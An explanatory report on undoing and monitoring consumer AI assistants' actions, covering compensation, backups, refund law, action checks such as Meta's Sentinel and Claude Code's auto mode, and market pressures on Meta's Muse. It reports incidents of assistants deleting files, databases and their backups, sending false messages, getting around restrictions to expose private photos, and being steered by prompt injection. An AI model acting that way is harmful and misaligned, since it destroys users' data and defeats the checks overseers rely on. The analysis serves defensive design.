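An assistant can't restore a snapshot of a railway's booking system, so mistakes there need a compensating action, such as a cancellation or refund. Software uses a transaction log of what the assistant did to determine what to offset. *Revisable by Design* (2026) traces the idea to the saga pattern, a database technique from 1987. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) adapts it by pairing each action with one that offsets it. If a task fails, the software offsets the logged actions in reverse order. For example, if the assistant created a folder and then shared it, the software would stop sharing the folder before deleting it.

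Compensation can fail, for example because a hotel refuses to cancel a booking, and it can also do further harm. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes research in which faults in rolling back an assistant led to double payments and unauthorised forwarding of mail. Restoring the assistant's context doesn't change anything outside it, so if the runtime returns the assistant to a point before it paid for a ticket, the assistant has no record of the payment and may pay again. The runtime can prevent this by checking the log before it repeats an action.

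### GoEx and its successors

Patil, Zhang and colleagues proposed building an assistant's whole runtime around undo in *GoEX* (2024). They argued that people find it hard to check an assistant's code before it runs and much easier to check the result afterwards. Their system, the Gorilla Execution Engine, therefore let the assistant act first and gave the user a way to reverse the action. Where reversal was impossible, the system limited the possible damage, for example by letting the assistant read email but not send it.

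One of the engine's two ways to undo a change was reversal, in which a language model wrote a second command to cancel the first. For files and databases, the engine could test both commands on a copy in a container. For web services, it recorded whether each reversal had worked, so that the model would be "wrong at most once". One mistake may be tolerable for a chat message but not for a bank transfer. Developers who wanted a guarantee could restrict the assistant to actions with approved reversals.

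With versioning, the engine kept the earlier state itself, either by holding a database change open until the user confirmed it or by saving folders with Git, a program that records a project's history. Versioning gave stronger guarantees but needed more storage or computing. For services such as Gmail, whose storage the engine couldn't control, Patil and colleagues suggested copying an email before deleting it.

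They acknowledged that checking the result isn't always enough. They wrote that tasting a cake may be better than reading its recipe, but that an audit report may require a check of the process. Checking only the result can also miss overreach. The assistant that posted a programmer's code on a forum also reported the right fix, so the programmer had no reason to undo anything.

*GoEX* is a design paper and reports no measurements. Later systems check more before an action takes effect. *Cordon* (2026) tries local changes in a shadow copy and holds outgoing actions in an outbox until it has checked them together. *POLAR* (2026) looks for a sequence of steps that would undo an action, and blocks the action if it doesn't seem reversible enough.

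Waghmare and Sufi compared a system that considers reversibility with a rule that asks the user before any change, using 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on test tasks. In 29 runs, an attack had succeeded and they could identify the harmful action. Their system would have asked the user about that action in all 29 runs, and the simpler rule would have asked in 18. All 11 extra cases came from treating web visits as a possible way for data to leak.

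The system did not reduce interruptions. Over 1,209 ordinary runs, it would have asked for permission 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 under the simpler rule. Letting the assistant add to files without asking, as long as a private copy existed, removed one of those prompts. Few of the recorded actions were file changes, so this might remove more prompts for an assistant that mostly edits documents. Undo seems unlikely to replace many permission prompts for mail and shopping.

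### Where the backups were

In early November 2026, William Baude, a constitutional law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes and went to lunch. He wrote on X, "Claude deleted a year of con law lecture notes and my current syllabus" (reproduced in PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły*, 2026).

Baude learned of the deletion from a message Claude had left him, according to Sina's *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026). Claude admitted the mistake and asked whether he could restore the files from Dropbox, an online storage service, or whether it should try. He recovered everything through Dropbox.

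Deleting a file from a Dropbox folder on a laptop normally deletes it from the online folder too, so synchronising files doesn't by itself back them up. Deleted files can be recovered because Dropbox keeps older versions on its servers. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, writes that Claude couldn't access these versions. That is plausible but not certain, since Baude hasn't disclosed which permissions Claude had, and Claude offered to attempt the recovery itself.

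TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports a developer's claim, made in a since-deleted Reddit post, that in September Claude Code removed 48,218 files in 103 seconds. Cross adds that the developer had told it to modify only a test copy and that nobody has independently verified the account.

SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes a test environment that contained links to the live files. Claude Code treated the links as ordinary folders and deleted the files they led to. The deletion also damaged the project's Git version history beyond recovery, because it was on the same computer. The developer had no remote backup.

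The startup PocketOS reportedly lost its backups in April. According to *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026), a programming assistant running on Claude Opus found an access key during a routine task, used it to delete the company's main database, then found and deleted the backups. Smith heard the story from the head of a company that sells protection against such incidents. Cross describes the key differently but also reports that the assistant deleted the backups.

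All three had some kind of older copy, but they differed in whether the assistant could damage it. An assistant must therefore not control its own backup. Its account should be unable to delete old versions, overwrite them or shorten how long the service keeps them. The assistant may read old versions, but a person should decide when to restore one.

Recovery needs the same caution as the original task. In August 2026, an assistant trying to undo an error mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*. Baude was probably wise to restore his files himself.

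At home, a backup disk that stays plugged in breaks the rule if the assistant can write to it. An online service with version history satisfies the rule only if the assistant can't log in and delete the old versions. Access to the user's email can defeat this protection if it lets the assistant reset the backup account's password.

### What consumer products can undo

Much of a user's ability to undo an assistant's actions comes from the connected services. A mail service may have a trash folder and a storage service may have version history, whichever assistant the user chooses. The assistant's maker can design it to use these features, for example so that it moves an email to the trash instead of deleting it permanently.

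Claude Cowork has a setting that forbids deletion, which would have prevented a loss like Baude's if he had been using Cowork with the setting on. The setting still allows overwriting, so it works best on a folder that also has version history.

Muse pays through Stripe's Link service, which gives its purchases some protection. Link issues single-use card numbers, which make theft harder. SiliconANGLE reports that its protections for assistants' orders also include guaranteed free returns, which help when the assistant buys the wrong item. A return still takes the user's time, and it doesn't help if they needed the right item that day.

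Nothing comparable exists for messages that people have already read. After the buyer of Robb's keyboard left, Muse sent an apology as a compensating action, but it couldn't undo his trip. Providers can reverse their own changes more easily than their assistants' actions. OpenAI withdrew a faulty version of GPT-4o within days but couldn't withdraw the advice it had already given.

### Getting money back by law

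When a seller refuses a refund, the law may provide another way to recover the money. The main US rules are designed for payments made by either the customer or a thief, so they fit badly when an assistant pays with the customer's permission.

| US rule | When it helps | Problem when an assistant pays |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card billing disputes | The charge is wrong, or the goods didn't arrive as agreed | The shop may have delivered exactly what the assistant ordered |
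| Limits on liability for unauthorised card use | Somebody without authority used the card, and the cardholder didn't benefit | The user gave the assistant authority to pay |
| Limits on liability for unauthorised electronic transfers | Somebody without authority took money from the account, and the customer didn't benefit | The rule excludes people to whom the customer gave access |
| Uniform Electronic Transactions Act | A person made an error while dealing with a seller's automated system | The assistant made the error, not the person |

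A cardholder normally has 60 days after the card company sends the statement to dispute a billing error in writing. Federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. With a debit card, the limit can rise to $500 if the customer waits more than two business days after learning of a loss or theft to report it, and a customer who reports after 60 days can owe even more.

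A user might argue that the assistant had authority to buy a train ticket but not a first-class one. In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), an Alabama appeals court rejected a similar argument. Martin had lent his card to a business associate and told him to charge no more than $500, but the associate charged about $5,300. The court held that this was not unauthorised use, because Martin had voluntarily let him use the card. One state court's decision about a human borrower doesn't settle the matter for AI assistants. It does suggest that a card company may be able to ignore a private spending limit it never agreed to, even when the assistant exceeded its authority by breaking that limit.

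Under the federal rule on electronic transfers, if a customer gives someone a card or login, that person's transfers count as authorised until the customer tells the bank that they no longer are. A user who disconnects an assistant after a bad payment should also tell the bank, although this protects only against later payments.

Prompt injection is a harder case. The official commentary on the rule treats a transfer as unauthorised if a thief obtained the customer's card or login through fraud. An attacker who plants instructions in an email also uses deception, but may never obtain the login, because the assistant uses it for them. A customer could argue that the attacker made the transfer, and a bank could reply that it came from software the customer had connected.

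The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, looks more promising because it mentions "electronic agents", meaning programs that act without a person reviewing each step. It lets an individual cancel a transaction after making an error with someone else's electronic agent, if that agent provided no way to prevent or correct the error. The individual must promptly report the error, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have benefited from them.

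For example, the rule might help a shopper who types 11 instead of 1 on a site that takes the order immediately. It fits badly when the shopper's own assistant orders 11, because the assistant is the shopper's electronic agent, not the seller's. The act also allows electronic agents to form a contract even if no person knew about it. Many shops show a page for reviewing the order, which weakens the customer's case even if the assistant clicked past it in a second. The rule may give more protection to people who deal with somebody else's assistant, so a buyer who mistypes an offer to a seller's assistant could have a right to cancel that the seller lacks.

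European Union law avoids much of this difficulty. Consumers can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, so it doesn't matter who made the mistake. The main exceptions include some purchases people are likely to delegate, such as most passenger transport and hotel bookings for particular dates.

### Does easy undo encourage riskier delegation?

People who expect to be able to reverse a mistake may give an assistant more to do and watch it less closely. The added risk could then cancel out the benefit. Let *n* be the chance that the user notices a failure before the deadline, and *r* the share of the damage that undo can reverse:

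Expected harm with undo = number of actions × chance of failure × damage × (1 − *n* × *r*)

If *n* is 80% and *r* is 90%, undo removes 72% of the expected harm, so the user could delegate about 3.6 times as many equally risky actions before the harm returned to its original level. If the user notices only 30% of failures in time, that multiple falls to about 1.4. These numbers are invented, but they show that undo can justify much less extra delegation when nobody is watching, such as when an assistant works overnight.

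A change in the kind of task is more worrying than a change in the number of tasks. A user who has often restored edited files might start letting the assistant send messages, for which *r* is close to zero. None of the studies described here tested whether undo has this effect. Experienced Claude Code users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more, which suggests that people can give an assistant more freedom and still supervise it, although most of those users are programmers.

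Providers should not withhold undo to keep people careful, because careful people would lose their files too. They can instead limit what the assistant does on its own according to how reversible each action is. Waghmare and Sufi suggest letting it make changes that can be reversed exactly and then notify the user. It would need approval or an agreed budget for compensable actions, and separate approval for each action that is hard to recover from. It would never take irreversible actions on its own.

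This would keep users from assuming that, because they can restore files, they can also take back messages and addresses. It would also mean more prompts, because in Waghmare and Sufi's draft list, more than half of the tools that change anything are in the irreversible class. A product could also show the deadline beside each completed action, such as "You can restore this file until 4 January". It could leave out the undo button where it would only delete the user's own copy of a message that someone else has read.

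## Monitoring by a second model and by the provider

Undo depends on somebody noticing a mistake before the deadline, and the user probably won't notice one at 3 am. With monitoring, a program, a second model or the provider's staff watches for mistakes. A fast enough monitor can also stop a harmful action before it takes effect.

### What each monitor can see

An action check examines one requested action before the runtime carries it out. A session monitor follows a whole task and can stop it partway. Cross-user monitoring looks for patterns across many people's accounts.

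| Monitor | What it sees | When it can act | Who learns of a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action check | One requested action, usually with the user's request or permissions | Before the action runs | The assistant, and sometimes the user |
| Session monitor | The series of actions in one task | Before the next action, but after earlier ones have run | The user, and sometimes the provider |
| Cross-user monitoring | Records or statistics from many accounts | Minutes to weeks after the first case | The provider's staff |

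Summer Yue wanted OpenClaw to help tidy her mail, so an action check might have allowed a single request to delete an old newsletter. A session monitor could have compared the growing number of deletions with her instruction to wait. The monitor would have needed its own copy of that instruction, because OpenClaw had apparently lost it when the runtime shortened the text. It would also have needed the power to halt the runtime, since telling the model to stop didn't work.

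Some attacks look ordinary even to a monitor that sees the whole session. In June 2026, Willison relayed reports that attackers had taken over Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support assistant to link a new email address to someone else's username. A customer who had lost access to an old address might make the same request. Dozens of such requests for well-known accounts in one afternoon would look more suspicious, but only Meta could see them together. Willison's simpler advice was not to let a support assistant hand over an account in one step.

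Anthropic prefers to inspect what a tool returns before the model reads it, although this adds a delay and misses some attacks. Using a small, fast model for the inspection can keep the delay short. Monitoring a whole session is harder when an assistant divides its work. Muse can start several subagents (helper assistants that each take part of a task), and one might read a bank statement while another writes an email using figures from it. A monitor that follows only the second subagent couldn't trace those figures to the bank statement.

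### Sentinel, step by step

Meta's Muse has an action check called Sentinel. Meta (2026) calls it an agent, but most of what the company describes is software that compares requests with permissions. A separate service, hatch-safety, contains the models that read text for signs of trouble. If Muse were booking the sister's train, the two would work roughly like this:

1. Muse opens the sister's email inside its runtime cell, the container that holds the assistant. The hatch-safety models inspect what goes to Muse's main model and what comes back, looking for threats such as planted instructions.
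2. Muse tries to contact the railway's website. According to Sheasha, every interaction with the outside world passes through Sentinel, which Muse can't override. Sentinel runs on the same virtual machine as Muse, but Meta keeps the two apart.
3. Sentinel looks for an existing permission that covers the request.
4. Sentinel allows the request, blocks it or asks the user. Meta gives sending an email and making a purchase as examples of actions that need the user's approval. David Singleton of Meta has said that this prompt goes straight to the user without passing through Muse's model, so a planted instruction can't make the model reword it.
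5. The user can look up the booking in an audit trail, which lists what Muse has done and what it plans to do.

Vellum, which sells a competing product, adds that Sentinel tracks data flow at the operating system's kernel level, including whether a program has taken in untrusted web content. If this is correct, Sentinel could treat uploads more strictly after Muse has read an untrusted page.

Meta's executives told Axios that Muse limits approval fatigue by carrying out lower-risk tasks without asking again if the user has already authorised them. But this makes Sentinel depend on how well the earlier permission matched what the user wanted.

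In Matt Robb's keyboard sale, Sentinel could establish that Muse had permission to send Marketplace messages, but not that its message "Yep I'm here!" was false. In its account to Robb, which Willison reproduces, Muse suggested that it should stop claiming he was home "when I can't verify that". To catch the mistake, a monitor would have needed to compare the message with Robb's location, which would mean collecting more private information about him.

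Sentinel also checks what leaves the virtual machine, so it isn't designed to catch damage that stays inside. For example, Muse could overwrite the only copy of a travel plan in its own workspace without sending anything over the network. Sentinel isn't designed to catch poor choices within a permission either. If Muse bought a train ticket for the wrong Saturday, it would use the same railway and payment service as it would for the right date.

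### Checks in Claude Code, ChatGPT and Chrome

Claude Code's auto mode replaces many permission prompts with an automated reviewer. Anthropic built it to reduce approval fatigue. It is meant mainly for work where a sandbox or another hard limit isn't available, so its mistakes matter more than they would inside a virtual machine.

Auto mode evaluates actions in context, whereas Sentinel mostly matches them to permissions. Auto mode can therefore block an action that the user's settings allow but the user's request doesn't justify. Refusals go first to Claude, which can look for an acceptable way to finish the task. After several refusals in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, so the action check also works as a simple session monitor.

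A reviewing model that relies on the user's request works poorly when the request itself is harmful. Anthropic writes that its model-based defences "anchor on user intent", so they detect nothing unusual when the user types the harmful instruction. This happened when the employee ran a researcher's prompt.

ChatGPT combines settings that the user controls with safety checks that OpenAI controls. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* explains that the settings determine when ChatGPT can read from a connected account or act on the user's behalf. These settings can't override a company's workspace rules. OpenAI's checks can also block an action the user has clearly requested, as they did when Michael and Roesner asked for an email that resembled a prompt injection. That was a false alarm, but the same block might have helped a user who had pasted in a stranger's text.

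In December 2025, Google described a narrower check for the Gemini assistant in its Chrome browser. A second model compares each proposed action with the user's goal. It receives a description of the action but not the raw web page, so text planted on the page can't reach it directly. If it rejects an action, the main model has to revise its plan, and after repeated failures the assistant can return control to the user. However, the second model may miss facts on the page that show whether an action is harmful, such as a notice that a button labelled "continue" also starts a subscription.

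### How many alarms are real

Anthropic reports that auto mode catches about 83% of overreach before it happens. It wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless actions. A user might conclude that an action it blocks is almost certainly overreach, but that depends on the base rate, which is the share of all actions that are overreach. Nobody has measured the base rate for consumer assistants. Suppose, purely for illustration, that it is 1 in 1,000. Then 100,000 actions include 100 cases of overreach and 99,900 harmless actions:

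Overreach caught = 100 × 83% = 83

Overreach missed = 100 − 83 = 17

Harmless actions blocked = 99,900 × 0.4% ≈ 400

The reviewer blocks 483 actions, of which only 83 (17%) are overreach, but it still cuts the overreach that goes ahead from 100 cases to 17. Most of the blocked actions are harmless because harmless actions outnumber overreach so heavily that mistakenly blocking even a small percentage of them produces a large number of blocks.

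If *b* is the base rate, the general formula is:

Share of blocked actions that are overreach = 0.83*b* ÷ [0.83*b* + 0.004(1 − *b*)]

The next table applies it to 100,000 actions at four assumed base rates.

| Assumed base rate | Overreach caught | Overreach missed | Harmless actions blocked | Share of blocks that are overreach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 830 | 170 | 396 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 83 | 17 | 400 | 17% |
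| 1 in 10,000 | 8 | 2 | 400 | 2% |
| 1 in 1 million | Less than 1 | Less than 1 | 400 | 0.02% |

As assistants improve, they overreach less often, so a larger share of the reviewer's alarms is false. A user who has seen 50 false alarms in a row may switch the reviewer off, even though its error rates haven't changed.

The earlier calculation for 5 million users assumed 100 million actions a day, of which one in a million went wrong at an average cost of $200. It included the harm a reviewer would prevent but not the cost of its false alarms. With Anthropic's error rates, the reviewer would prevent $16,600 of harm a day and block about 400,000 harmless actions. If each false alarm cost the user ten cents' worth of time, the false alarms would cost $40,000 a day, more than the reviewer saved. If one action in 1,000 went wrong, the reviewer would prevent $16.6 million of harm a day for about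 the same cost.

One remedy is to check fewer actions. In OpenAI's illustrative snapshot of Codex, only 7.2% of actions needed to go outside the sandbox. If the reviewer checked only those actions, and its error rate stayed the same, the 400,000 false alarms would fall to 28,800. The sandbox would have to limit the damage from the actions the reviewer didn't check.

A provider can also make the reviewer stricter where mistakes are expensive. Let *p* be the chance that an action is overreach, *D* the damage if it is, and *C* the cost of stopping a harmless action. Blocking is worthwhile when:

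*p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

If *C* is ten cents, the reviewer should block a payment that could lose $200 when the chance of overreach is above 0.05%. It should block a file edit that would cost $1 to undo only when the chance is above about 9%. A reviewer that used one threshold for both would either block too many edits or allow too many payments.

The 83% figure comes from a programming assistant and may not hold for shopping or email. It is also an average, so auto mode might catch nearly every unrequested deletion while missing most unrequested messages. For a user who mainly wants help with messages, the catch rate would then be well below 83%. Judges can also disagree about what counts as overreach, so some of the errors depend on who labelled the examples.

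### Privacy removes evidence

Monitoring requires records of what an assistant has read and done. For a consumer assistant, those records include the user's correspondence and purchases, and often other people's messages. Denying the provider access to these records protects everyone's privacy, but it also hides mistakes and misuse from the provider.

Companies had a form of this problem with Claude Cowork. Their security software was kept out of its virtual machine, so administrators had to rely on reading logs afterwards. Cowork connects to other software through local programs, which Anthropic later moved out of the virtual machine, partly because they were harder to audit inside it.

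Meta, which provides Muse, has policies that forbid it to look inside users' virtual machines, but Singleton acknowledged that it would be technically possible, SiliconANGLE reports. Meta's planned Confidential VM would prevent this access with encryption rather than policy, using a key that only the user holds.

Ordinary encrypted messaging isn't enough for this, because the computer that runs the model has to read a message to answer it. *Meta AI's Incognito Chat* explains that Meta's solution for another product is a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that even the computer's owner can't read. Meta described the approach in April 2025, while preparing a service called Private Processing for WhatsApp. Before sending anything, the user's device checks that the protected area is running software listed in an outside organisation's public log.

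Meta acknowledged then that observing such a system can be "at odds with the goal of confidential computing". It planned to let only approved kinds of log entry, such as error reports, leave the system, and to watch the host computers for signs of abuse. It also designed the service so that the company wouldn't know which user was connected to which machine. This makes it harder for a dishonest employee to target one person, but it also means Meta wouldn't know whom to warn if a machine behaved suspiciously.

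WhatsApp's service was simpler to protect in one respect, because it keeps no messages after a session, while Muse has to keep files and memories for months. If something went wrong, a Confidential VM would therefore contain a detailed record of it, but Meta could read that record only if the user shared it.

After the keyboard sale, Meta reviewed the activity with Robb. With a Confidential VM, he would have had to give Meta the records first. Someone using Muse to send scam messages would have no reason to share those records. Sentinel could still check actions if it stayed on the encrypted machine, but Meta could no longer search many users' accounts for copies of the same malicious email.

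### Monitoring without reading everything

A provider can run checks where the data already is, on the user's device or inside the encrypted machine, so that it doesn't have to read the user's email itself. If researchers discover a new attack, the provider can send an updated check to every user, as antivirus companies do with new definitions. The provider still needs some way to discover new attacks, and it has less user data to find them with than before.

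Aggregate analysis can fill part of this gap by reporting totals instead of conversations. A long-established survey method, randomised response, protects even the individual answers. Each assistant tosses an imaginary coin. On heads, it truthfully reports whether it blocked a suspicious email that day. On tails, it tosses again and reports "yes" or "no" at random. Nobody can tell whether one assistant's "yes" is true, but the provider can estimate the total:

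True share = 2 × share answering "yes" − 0.5

With 5 million assistants, the random answers would typically throw the estimate off by about 2,000. An attack that reached 50,000 assistants would stand out, but one that reached 500 would be lost in that error. The provider would learn that the larger attack was happening, but not whose accounts to protect. It could disable a vulnerable connector for everyone but couldn't contact the victims individually.

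Users can also hold the records themselves. Muse's audit trail does this in part, and Meta planned to let WhatsApp users get a log of their requests to Private Processing and the data they shared. The list of planned actions in Muse's trail is especially useful because the user can still prevent those actions. Few people will read a long log regularly, though, so it may be most useful after something has gone wrong.

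A log is good evidence only if the assistant can add to it but not rewrite it, for the same reason that an assistant shouldn't control its own backups. The archive that Peter James obtained from Muse contained activity logs, so Muse could read at least some of its own records, but his test didn't show whether it could change them. A log should also record automatic approvals. Otherwise, a user could miss something the assistant did without asking, as when Claude created an email draft.

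### Who answers the alarm

Anthropic's laboratory monitoring can alert a human, and a company may have a security team to respond to alarms. A household has no such team, so the product has to stop by itself, alert the user or pass the alarm to the provider.

An automatic stop is the fastest response and works while the user is asleep. In the example with 100,000 actions, it would let only 17 cases of overreach go ahead, but it would also block up to 400 harmless actions. Stopping before a purchase is usually less disruptive than stopping halfway through a task. A product can limit the disruption by holding only the suspicious action and letting unrelated work continue.

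If the product asks the user about each blocked action, most of the harmless ones can go ahead, but so can some of the overreach. In Yan's experiment, people with the automated reviewer approved 46% of the overreach they saw. At that rate, users would approve 38 of the 83 cases the monitor had caught. Including the 17 it missed, 55 of the original 100 would go ahead, more than three times as many as with an automatic stop.

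That argues for letting users overrule some alarms but not others. A user may reasonably insist on buying a lamp that the monitor considers unnecessary, but sending a password to an unknown address is rarely worth allowing, even if the user clicks "yes". Pogorelec (2026), in *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf*, reports that Meta recommends human confirmation before irreversible actions by systems built on its Muse Wonder models. For those actions, the system should treat no response as a refusal, so that it doesn't go ahead because the user slept through the alert.

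Users also need to understand what they are being warned about. The technology writer John Gruber, whom Willison quotes, compares Muse to a power saw. People know a saw can cut off their fingers, but he doubts users realise how powerful Muse is. They could judge an alert that reads "Muse tried to send your address to someone you haven't met" more easily than one that reads "network request blocked by policy".

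The alert also has to reach the right person. In the Instagram takeovers, the attacker was talking to the support assistant, so a warning in that chat would have gone to the attacker. Meta would have had to contact the account's owner through the old email address or a device the owner already used.

Provider staff know more about attacks than most users, but they couldn't review every alarm. Reviewing 400,000 false alarms a day at two minutes each would take about 13,300 hours, or the full working day of nearly 1,700 people. If only one action in a million were overreach, they would find about 83 real cases a day. They would also have to read private messages to judge many of the alarms, and still might not know whether the user had wanted the assistant to take the action.

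Provider review makes more sense for problems that affect many people at once, because a user acting alone can protect only one account. Staff can examine a sample of alarms, with the users' permission, and then block a malicious address or disable a faulty connector for everyone. The first victims may already have lost data by then.

All these alarms go to the user or the provider, even when someone else is about to suffer the consequences. If a monitor had flagged "Yep I'm here!" at 9:27, it would have alerted Robb, who was out, rather than the buyer already waiting outside Robb's building.

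## How product and market pressures loosen the limits

The provider decides what a monitor checks, when a permission prompt appears and how much of a computer the assistant can access, and it can change any of these with an update. An assistant that has more access and asks for permission less often is usually easier to use and sell. A provider can loosen the limits by granting access by default, showing fewer prompts, or making an exception where a limit causes crashes or incompatibility. It can also launch before fixing known faults, or choose a source of income that depends on access. Meta did most of these things in its first ten weeks with Muse.

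### How Meta launched Muse

Vishal Shah, a vice president at Meta, said the company delayed Muse in April 2026 to make it more secure, according to the Reuters report *Meta launches AI agent that can access other apps to send emails* (Paul, 2026). He said the extra work had let Muse "cross the threshold" of Meta's minimum requirements for safety, security, privacy and performance.

Muse almost certainly launched on Tuesday 8 September, the date supported by Reuters, Axios and ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). Koebler writes that it came out 11 days after 27 August, which would be 7 September, but also describes 18 September as ten days after the launch in the same article, which fits the 8th.

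Employees were still reporting faults that week. Paul saw internal posts reporting that Muse had uploaded sensitive information without permission. In another case, when asked to identify the toys in pictures from a child's birthday party, Muse got around its restrictions and exposed a person's private iCloud photos. Others complained about reliability. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, kept having to log back in, and a colleague's ticket monitor stopped refreshing after about 15 minutes. One employee was delighted, and called Muse "the third participant" on a three-week honeymoon in Indonesia. Meta did not immediately comment on the specific incidents.

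These posts show that Meta launched while its own staff were still finding serious problems, but not how common the problems were or whether the people who approved the launch knew about them. Employees test a product to find and report faults, and a company that waited for the reports to stop might never release anything.

Meta's engineers began an urgent push to fix the virtual machine flaws on 27 August, 12 days before the launch, after what an internal post called "a sudden spike" in reported escapes. Koebler quotes an anonymous Meta source who felt that managers wanted fixes as fast as possible without delaying the release. The source described "half-baked protections being rushed out to enable the launch" and said many senior engineers considered a massive data breach inevitable.

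That is one person's account, and Koebler notes that a security push before a major launch isn't unusual. The internal post says the work lasted a "handful of weeks and weekends", so some of it may have continued after people started connecting their mailboxes. Meta replied that it was proud of its work to make Muse safe, secure and private.

An outside researcher then found a flaw that could have given an attacker access to a user's virtual machine, including the emails and files on it. Reuters' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports* (2026) relays details from an internal incident report that The Information obtained. Meta initially rated the flaw SEV-2, the third-highest of five levels, which it typically uses for incidents with significant impact. "Initially" suggests that the rating later changed, but Reuters doesn't give a later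 rating. A lower rating alone would be poor evidence that Meta was playing the problem down, since the company may have found that fewer people were exposed.

Meta also decided to add a clearer safety warning to Muse. A warning may make some people more careful about what they connect, but it doesn't reduce what an attacker could reach in the accounts people still connect. Adding a warning also costs the provider much less than removing a connector would.

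Peter James's export of 6.8 gigabytes of files raised the separate question of who decides what counts as a fault. James reported it through Meta's rewards programme for security flaws. If Meta intends users to be able to export everything on their own virtual machine, Muse worked correctly. But most users would never want the machine's set-up scripts, while an attacker who hijacked the assistant might. The archive also contained the names of connectors that Meta had apparently not yet released, including ones for Slack, Dropbox and the prediction market Polymarket.

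### What the download figures can explain

Muse grew very fast. TMTPost (2026), in *Meta已经想清楚Muse靠什么赚钱*, gives estimates from two companies that track app downloads, Sensor Tower and Apptopia:

| Date or period | Estimate |
|---|---|
| By 18 September | About 730,000 downloads, and first place among free iPhone apps in the US |
| First 12 days, worldwide | 2.8 million downloads |
| First 12 days, iPhones and iPads in the US and Canada | 1.8 million downloads, compared with 1.3 million for ChatGPT's app in 2023 |
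| By 25 September | More than 3.4 million downloads |

The comparison with ChatGPT makes Muse look somewhat better than it should, because Meta promoted Muse through Instagram and Facebook, offered free usage as an incentive and ran national television advertisements. By late October, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was saying more than 10 million people had used it. Paul (2026) adds in *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* that around a quarter of people who have set up an account return each day.

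These figures all came after the 8 September launch, so they can't explain the decision to launch then. They matter more for what Meta does next. Once millions of people rely on a connector, removing it for a month of repairs would disrupt their routines and might send them to a competitor. OpenAI announced dots three weeks after Muse came out, though Reece (2026), in *Muse's mission*, points out that OpenAI had released most of the pieces months earlier under a name that few people associated with personal errands.

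Fast growth also tempts companies to use people for tasks the product can't yet handle. *Meta is testing human callers behind its Muse AI agent, Reuters reports* (Stanciuc, 2026) says that contractors quietly placed some of the phone calls users requested through Muse, and that Meta staff raised privacy concerns. Users who trust the isolation of a virtual machine may not expect a contractor to hear private details, such as why they are rescheduling a medical appointment.

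### Access that came with the set-up

In November, Muse surprised a Meta employee by reminding her to answer her sister's message on Signal, a messaging app she had not connected to Muse. A colleague found that Muse's default set-up on Android phones included permission to read notifications, according to Paul. Signal encrypts messages in transit, but the recipient's phone has to decrypt them to display them, and notifications can contain the text.

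Reuters repeated the test with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society. When testers asked Muse to read Signal messages, it read the notifications on Android. On a Mac, it combined screenshots with the accessibility controls that Apple provides for people with disabilities. Neither method used Meta's connector system, so the assistant could read a user's messages even if their list of connectors showed no messaging app.

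Meta's spokesperson, Daniel Roberts, called the examples "isolated incidents" and said that Muse can access other apps only through permissions users explicitly grant. Roberts and the employee could both be right, because a user may agree to notification access while setting up the app without realising that it covers every private message that appears on the screen.

Other employees received messages that seemed meant for someone else. One, who had asked Muse only about fishing weather and tides, also got balances for two bank accounts and feared they were a stranger's. Roberts said that many such messages were hallucinations, made up by the model, and that Meta had already dealt with them. Reuters could not establish which explanation was correct. Real balances would mean that the isolation between users had failed, which is much more serious than a model inventing them.

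An earlier complaint shows how hard such cases are to settle. In September, Jason Aten, a columnist for the business magazine *Inc.*, said that Muse had read his private messages on his Mac, and Meta denied that it had done so without his consent. In *Muse privacy and trust*, Reece (2026) describes trying to reproduce the problem with his own Mac app. The operating system stopped the app from opening the message database unless the user had granted full disk access, and showed a prompt when the app tried to go through another program. Reece concluded that Meta was probably right, but he tested only those two routes, and Reuters later found that Muse could read Signal through screenshots. The Reuters finding doesn't establish what happened on Aten's computer, but it does mean that locking the database was not enough to keep messages private from an assistant that could see the screen.

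### Earning from what the assistant can reach

Muse launched without advertising. Most people could use it free, and heavy users could pay $20 or $100 a month. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told Axios that the company was also exploring income from commerce. At Meta's annual conference later that month, Zuckerberg said he expected to profit over time by "taking a small fee from transactions", according to Reece.

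In October, Zuckerberg told investors that Meta would charge businesses when Muse helped them complete a sale, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*. Bell (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* that Zuckerberg expects Muse to bring in more revenue per user than Meta's other apps. Sunny K S adds in *Meta's Muse AI* that Zuckerberg wants this income sooner.

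A fee on sales gives a provider a reason to want fewer interruptions. Suppose an assistant makes a million purchases a month at an average of $50, and the provider earns 2% of each. A permission prompt leads users to abandon 3% of the purchases, and two-thirds of those are ones they would have regretted:

Fees the provider loses = 30,000 × $50 × 2% = $30,000

Unwanted purchases users avoid = 20,000 × $50 = $1,000,000

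The prompt is well worth having for users, but on this calculation it only costs the provider money. The figures are invented, because Meta has promised only that its fee will be small, and they leave out how a bad purchase affects the provider. Users may return the goods, and if the provider has to give back its fee, it gains little from the sale. They may also stop trusting the assistant with money. Free returns on orders paid for through Stripe's Link service therefore protect users and also give the provider more reason to prevent bad purchases.

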